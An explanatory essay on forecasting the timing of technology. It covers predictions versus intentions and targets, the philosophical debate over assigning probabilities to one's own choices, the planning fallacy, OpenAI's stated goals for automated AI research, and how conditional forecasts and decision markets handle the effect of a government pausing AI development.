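"We will finish in March" can express a prediction, an intention or a target. A prediction is a claim about what will probably happen, and it should rest on evidence, such as how long similar projects took. An intention is a plan the speaker has settled on, and it rests on her reasons for finishing in March. A target is a date managers set to direct people's work. They may choose a date they expect to miss, because people would work more slowly towards an easier one.

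*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, separates predicting from deciding with a thought experiment. You let neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. You can now predict that you will go for a walk, though you have not decided to. If you had decided to go, your view of your future would rest instead on your reasons for walking.

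Predictions, intentions and targets are judged differently once the date has passed. If a prediction fails, the forecaster was wrong or unlucky. Someone who drops an intention may have had a good reason to change her mind. A missed target may still have sped up the work, since a team that aimed for March and finished in April might otherwise have taken until July.

### Can you put a probability on your own choice?

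The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. As Levi put it, deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, a minister who is deciding whether to fund a reactor has no use for a probability that she will. Her advisers can still think it 70% likely, and she may have thought so herself last week.

If they are right, she can't forecast the reactor's opening date either. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, notes that the thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the choice. Suppose the reactor has a 60% chance of opening by 2040 if she funds it and a 10% chance if she doesn't. If she puts the overall chance at 40%, she implies that the chance of her funding it is

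(40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 60%.

So if she can't assign a probability to her own decision, she can't assign an overall probability to the opening date. She can only say what would happen under each choice.

The main argument for the thesis is about betting. Philosophers often measure someone's probability for an event by the most she would pay for a bet on it. For example, if she would pay up to $70 for a bet that returns $100 in the event of rain, her probability of rain is 70%.

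Suppose a manager must launch a product in either March or June, and June would earn $4 million more. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 million and pays $15 million if she launches in March. She should take it and launch in March, because the $5 million she gains on the bet exceeds the $4 million she gives up. If the bet instead cost $4 million and paid $6 million, she would gain only $2 million, so she should refuse it and launch in June. Both bets cost two-thirds of their payout, so she would treat them alike if her willingness to bet reflected a probability. Spohn concluded that her choice depends on the size of the gain, so her bets reveal no probability for her own act.

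Levi goes further and rejects assigning a probability to the manager's choice while she is still deciding. She prefers June, so she should be willing to pay almost $100 for a bet that returns $100 if she launches in June, since she can make sure of winning. By the usual measure, her probability of launching in June is then 100%. But if she is certain that she won't launch in March, Levi thinks March is no longer an option and she has nothing left to decide.

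Rabinowicz replies that buying the bet and deciding to launch are separate acts. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she should not accelerate unless she is sure she will change lanes. Similarly, the manager should pay nearly $100 for the bet only if she is sure she will then choose June.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek attributes the difficulty to using bets to measure probabilities. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would change the probability it is meant to measure. This seems the right diagnosis, since people can still assign a probability to an event when betting on it would give a bad measurement.

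Hájek also argues that people have good evidence about their own choices. Suppose you are deciding between jobs at two universities, and one raises its offer by $10,000. You can reasonably think you are now more likely to go there, even if you are still deciding. You know your own inclinations and most of what outsiders know about you, so it would be odd if they could estimate your choice and you couldn't. He finds the thesis especially implausible for groups. That matters here because companies and governments make most of the important decisions about technology. While a board argues about a launch date, the company's forecasters can estimate what the board will decide.

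In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answered that he had never called the probabilities people assign to their own choices incoherent in themselves. He thought them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because someone choosing between options needs to know what would follow from each one, not how likely she is to choose it. In his earlier paper, Rabinowicz suggested using them to avoid spending time on options that one is very unlikely to take.

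The philosopher James Joyce agreed with Levi that beliefs about one's own choice do not help to justify that choice. But he thought people need such beliefs in order to act deliberately, and that the beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not. Both sides can accept that someone deliberating may set aside evidence about what she is likely to do.

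This dispute has only a limited effect on forecasts of when a technology will arrive. Levi accepted that people can predict the choices they will make later. A minister deciding on this year's budget can therefore estimate how she will decide next year's, much as she would estimate a colleague's decision. A reactor that takes fifteen years to build depends on dozens of such decisions. Even if Levi is right, the only decision the minister cannot assign a probability to is the one she is making now, and for that one she can compare the dates that would follow from each option.

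### Resolving to do what you may fail to do

The harder problem is what to do with evidence that you will fail. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, along with a puzzle that everyone who makes decisions faces.

Berislav Marušić addresses this question in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency*. Suppose you enter a lottery for a place in a marathon. You can't affect whether you win a place, so you should go by the odds. Whether you would then train for months and run the race is also uncertain, since many people give up, but that is largely up to you. Marušić argues that if you have good reason to run, you can rationally resolve to do it and believe that you will, even though the evidence suggests that you may well fail. If you only calculated your chance of giving up, you would be treating your own effort as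 something outside your control.

One objection is that other people may depend on the result. A charity that has to budget for your sponsorship money needs to know how many runners drop out, however sincere you are. You can also use the evidence yourself without giving up on the resolution. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds that several arguments against using predictions of your own conduct when deciding what to do do not justify a complete ban. It also holds that what you would ideally do still matters, even if you expect to fall short. For example, an engineer who usually finishes late can start earlier or warn her customer, but her record doesn't excuse her for being late again.

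Marušić's argument gives little support to a company that believes it will meet its own deadline. A company can decide to keep paying researchers until March 2028, but it can't decide whether their experiments will work by then. A runner's determination may give her good reason to believe that she will finish a marathon, but it is much weaker evidence that she will finish in under three hours.

### Underestimating your own work

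Hájek is probably right that people have more evidence about their own actions than outsiders do, but people often use that evidence badly. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. In one experiment, 37 psychology students estimated when they would finish their final-year theses. On average they expected to take 33.9 days, or 27.4 if everything went as well as it possibly could and 48.6 if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

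They took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case prediction. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

In other experiments, the same team asked people to think aloud while making predictions. Most imagined how the work would go from start to finish and said little about how long earlier projects had taken. When they did remember earlier delays, they tended to blame unusual events they did not expect to happen again. The bias disappeared when the researchers got people to connect their past experience with the current prediction.

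People who predicted how long others would take paid more attention to past delays than people predicting their own times, but they overestimated the time needed. A company's own forecast may therefore be too early, and a sceptical outsider's too late.

Student assignments are very different from AI research, and some of the students may have given a target when the researchers wanted a prediction. Still, a team can easily adjust its forecasts for past delays. If its past projects took on average 64% longer than planned, it should expect a new 18-month project to take about 30 months. It may not want to announce that date, though, because people who think they have 30 months may take 40.

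### OpenAI's two dates

In October 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI had set "internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

Journalists described the same dates differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) called them an aim. The Information called them a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" them, as though reporting progress. Altman's own words fit a target best, because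 he gave no probability and his statement that he may totally fail is not a claim that success is likely.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not explained what an intern would have to do or how often it would have to succeed. So OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had met it. OpenAI did not report how many chips the intern used.

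OpenAI's data show real progress, but how much dependsheavily on the definition. OpenAI classified more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed as needing human intervention at least once. In November it published an update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that estimates how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
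|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after the deadline, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person up to a day. Their success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. These results do not contradict OpenAI's claim, since its definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. But a critic who expected an intern to finish most day-long tasks alone could say that OpenAI missed its goal.

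Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI reached the goal as she would define it. She also thinks the company would announce success 90% of the time if it had reached the goal, and 50% of the time if it had not, by choosing an easier definition. The announcement should then raise her confidence from 50% to only 64%. She learns much more from the detailed success rates.

They also allow a rough forecast. The odds of success on the longer tasks, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose 3.6-fold in seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, agents working alone would complete 80% of those tasks by about September 2027, six months before the second deadline. This forecast relies on only two data points, and the staff changed the tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. It also doesn't cover the hardest part of the second goal, which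 is choosing what to research. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, but OpenAI's staff told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure how long that would last.

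The wording of the March 2028 goal has varied too. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that AI might be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff by March 2028. That is much easier to achieve than "a true automated AI researcher". By September OpenAI was again aiming for an automated researcher, but one working under human supervision. Anyone who wants to grade the goal in 2028 should write down now which version they mean.

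OpenAI could also decide not to build an automated researcher by March 2028. In September it promised to slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough, and in November it warned readers not to take its reports as a sign that it intended to let AI improve itself without people. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both whether OpenAI could meet the date and whether it would choose to.

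### Forecasts with conditions

Many forecasters separate what is technically possible from what people will decide by making conditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project, for example, has given dates on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Readers can then adjust for how likely they think governments are to slow progress. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one. Two readers could accept both estimates but disagree about what governments will do. One who thinks a slowdown is 30% likely should put the overall chance at 32.5%, and one who thinks it 80% likely should put it at 20%.

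*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post, suggests that some of the wide disagreement about the dangers of AI comes from unstated assumptions about how people will respond to them. One expert may assume that governments will regulate strictly and another that they won't. If both stated their assumptions, readers could see how much they really disagree.

Readers of a conditional forecast may forget the condition and take a date that assumes the fastest possible progress as the most likely date. The forecast can also become impossible to grade if its condition fails. After the pauses of 2026, AI was no longer progressing quite as fast as technically feasible. If the milestone comes late, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition failed, but nobody will know whether they would have been right if it had held.

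The condition also has to be precise. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models. Over the following week, in the training work it analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the power used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A forecast of what happens "if OpenAI pauses" could mean a pause on one family of models or on everything the company trains, and these could have very different effects on the date.

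### When a pause is bad news

Even a precise conditional forecast may not show what effect a government's decision would have. "If the government pauses AI" can mean either "if we learn that it has paused" or "if we make it pause". Statisticians call the first conditioning and the second intervening, and one can raise the probability of an outcome while the other lowers it.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be progressing fast or slowly. Governments are more likely to pause development if they see fast progress, so they pause it in 80% of cases where progress is fast and 20% of cases where it is slow. A pause delays the technology in both cases, lowering the chance that it arrives by 2030 from 90% to 50% if progress is fast and from 10% to 5% if it is slow.

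In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such worlds, 500 are fast and 500 are slow. Governments pause in 400 of the fast worlds and 100 of the slow ones. The technology arrives by 2030 in 200 of those fast worlds and 5 of those slow ones, which is 205 of the 500 worlds with a pause, or 41%. Governments don't pause in the other 100 fast worlds and 400 slow ones. The technology arrives by 2030 in 90 of those fast worlds and 40 of those slow ones, which is 130 of the 500 worlds without a pause, or 26%.

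Someone who hears that the government has paused should therefore think early arrival *more* likely, because the pause is a sign that progress was fast. But if somebody imposed a pause on all 1,000 worlds, the technology would arrive by 2030 in 27.5% of them (250 fast and 25 slow), compared with 50% if somebody prevented every pause.

| Chance of arrival by 2030 | With a pause | Without a pause |
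|---|---|---|
| In a fast world | 50% | 90% |
| In a slow world | 5% | 10% |
| After learning what the government chose | 41% | 26% |
| After imposing the choice on every world | 27.5% | 50% |

A minister deciding whether to pause should use one of the first two rows if she knows whether she is in a slow or a fast world, and the last row if she doesn't. She should not use the third row, because pausing would not turn a slow world into a fast one. If secret reports of rapid progress are making her want to pause, those reports are evidence about which world she is in, and signing the order gives her no further evidence.

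In a Newcomb problem, an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that people who are deliberating can create evidence about their own acts that outweighs any earlier link between such acts and the state of the world. For example, once a minister knows why she is pausing AI development, the record of when other governments paused no longer helps her judge how fast AI is moving. The public does not know her reasons, so the pause is still evidence for them.

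### Betting on the decision

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson has proposed as a way to choose policies. Traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the government chooses the option with the better forecast. One contract might pay $1 if the technology arrives by 2030 and the government has paused. If the government doesn't pause, the exchange cancels the trades and refunds the traders. A second contract works the same way, but applies only if the government doesn't pause.

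If traders expect the government to behave as in the example, they should pay 41 cents for the first contract and 26 cents for the second. Both prices are correct, but a government that wants to delay the technology would take them as a reason not to pause, and would raise the chance of early arrival from 27.5% to 50%.

A defender of decision markets could reply that this happens only because the government knows something that traders don't. If the government published its reports on AI progress before trading began, traders would know which kind of world they were in. In a fast world the prices would be 50 and 90 cents, which would correctly favour a pause. This is a good reply when a government can publish what it knows, but reports on AI progress may contain military or commercial secrets, and officials may act on impressions they never write down.

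The government could instead promise to follow the market whatever its own staff thought. A pause would then no longer be a sign of fast progress, so the first price should fall to 27.5 cents. But traders who are sure that the government will pause also know that the exchange will cancel every trade in the second contract. They could trade it at any price without losing money, so its price would be a poor guide to what would happen without a pause.

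Making some decisions at random can avoid this problem. Suppose that after trading ends, the government randomly selects 5% of cases and tosses a coin in each to decide whether to pause. The exchange cancels the trades in all other cases. A pause decided by a coin toss isn't evidence of anything else, so the prices should be 27.5 and 50 cents. The government would have to act against its own judgement in one in 40 cases. An agency that awards hundreds of small research grants might accept that, but it is hard to imagine a government letting a coin decide whether to pause AI.

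Forecasters who can't draw lots can ask more detailed questions. They could estimate the chance of fast progress, and the chance of early arrival with and without a pause, both if progress is fast and if it isn't. Those figures are enough to calculate the last row of the table. This method works only if they have identified everything that affects both the decision and the date. If governments also tend to pause after an accident, and accidents are more common when companies are close to a breakthrough, the forecasters have to allow for accidents as well.

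### Warnings meant to be averted

Someone who issues a warning wants to say what will happen if nobody acts. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the difficulty this creates for climate scientists. If they allow for the measures that governments will probably take, their forecasts may sound too mild to prompt those measures. If they don't, the forecasts will probably turn out too gloomy. The post's remedy is again a pair of conditional forecasts, one assuming the world responds and one assuming it doesn't.

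In the pause example, the forecaster also has to be careful about what she means by "if nobody acts". Suppose she wants to warn that the technology could arrive dangerously early. Her overall forecast for 2030 is 33.5%, because a pause is as likely as not. In worlds where governments do not pause, the chance is 26%, but this makes doing nothing look safer than it is, because governments mostly do nothing when progress is slow and there is less to worry about. Her warning should use 50%, the chance of early arrival if nobody paused even in worlds where progress is fast.

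This makes her warning hard to grade fairly. Across many similar cases where governments did nothing, the technology would arrive early only 26% of the time, so a grader might conclude that she had exaggerated the danger by a factor of two. A fair grader would have to assess fast and slow worlds separately. She can help by stating in advance how to tell them apart, for example by naming the score on a particular benchmark that would count as fast progress by the end of 2027.
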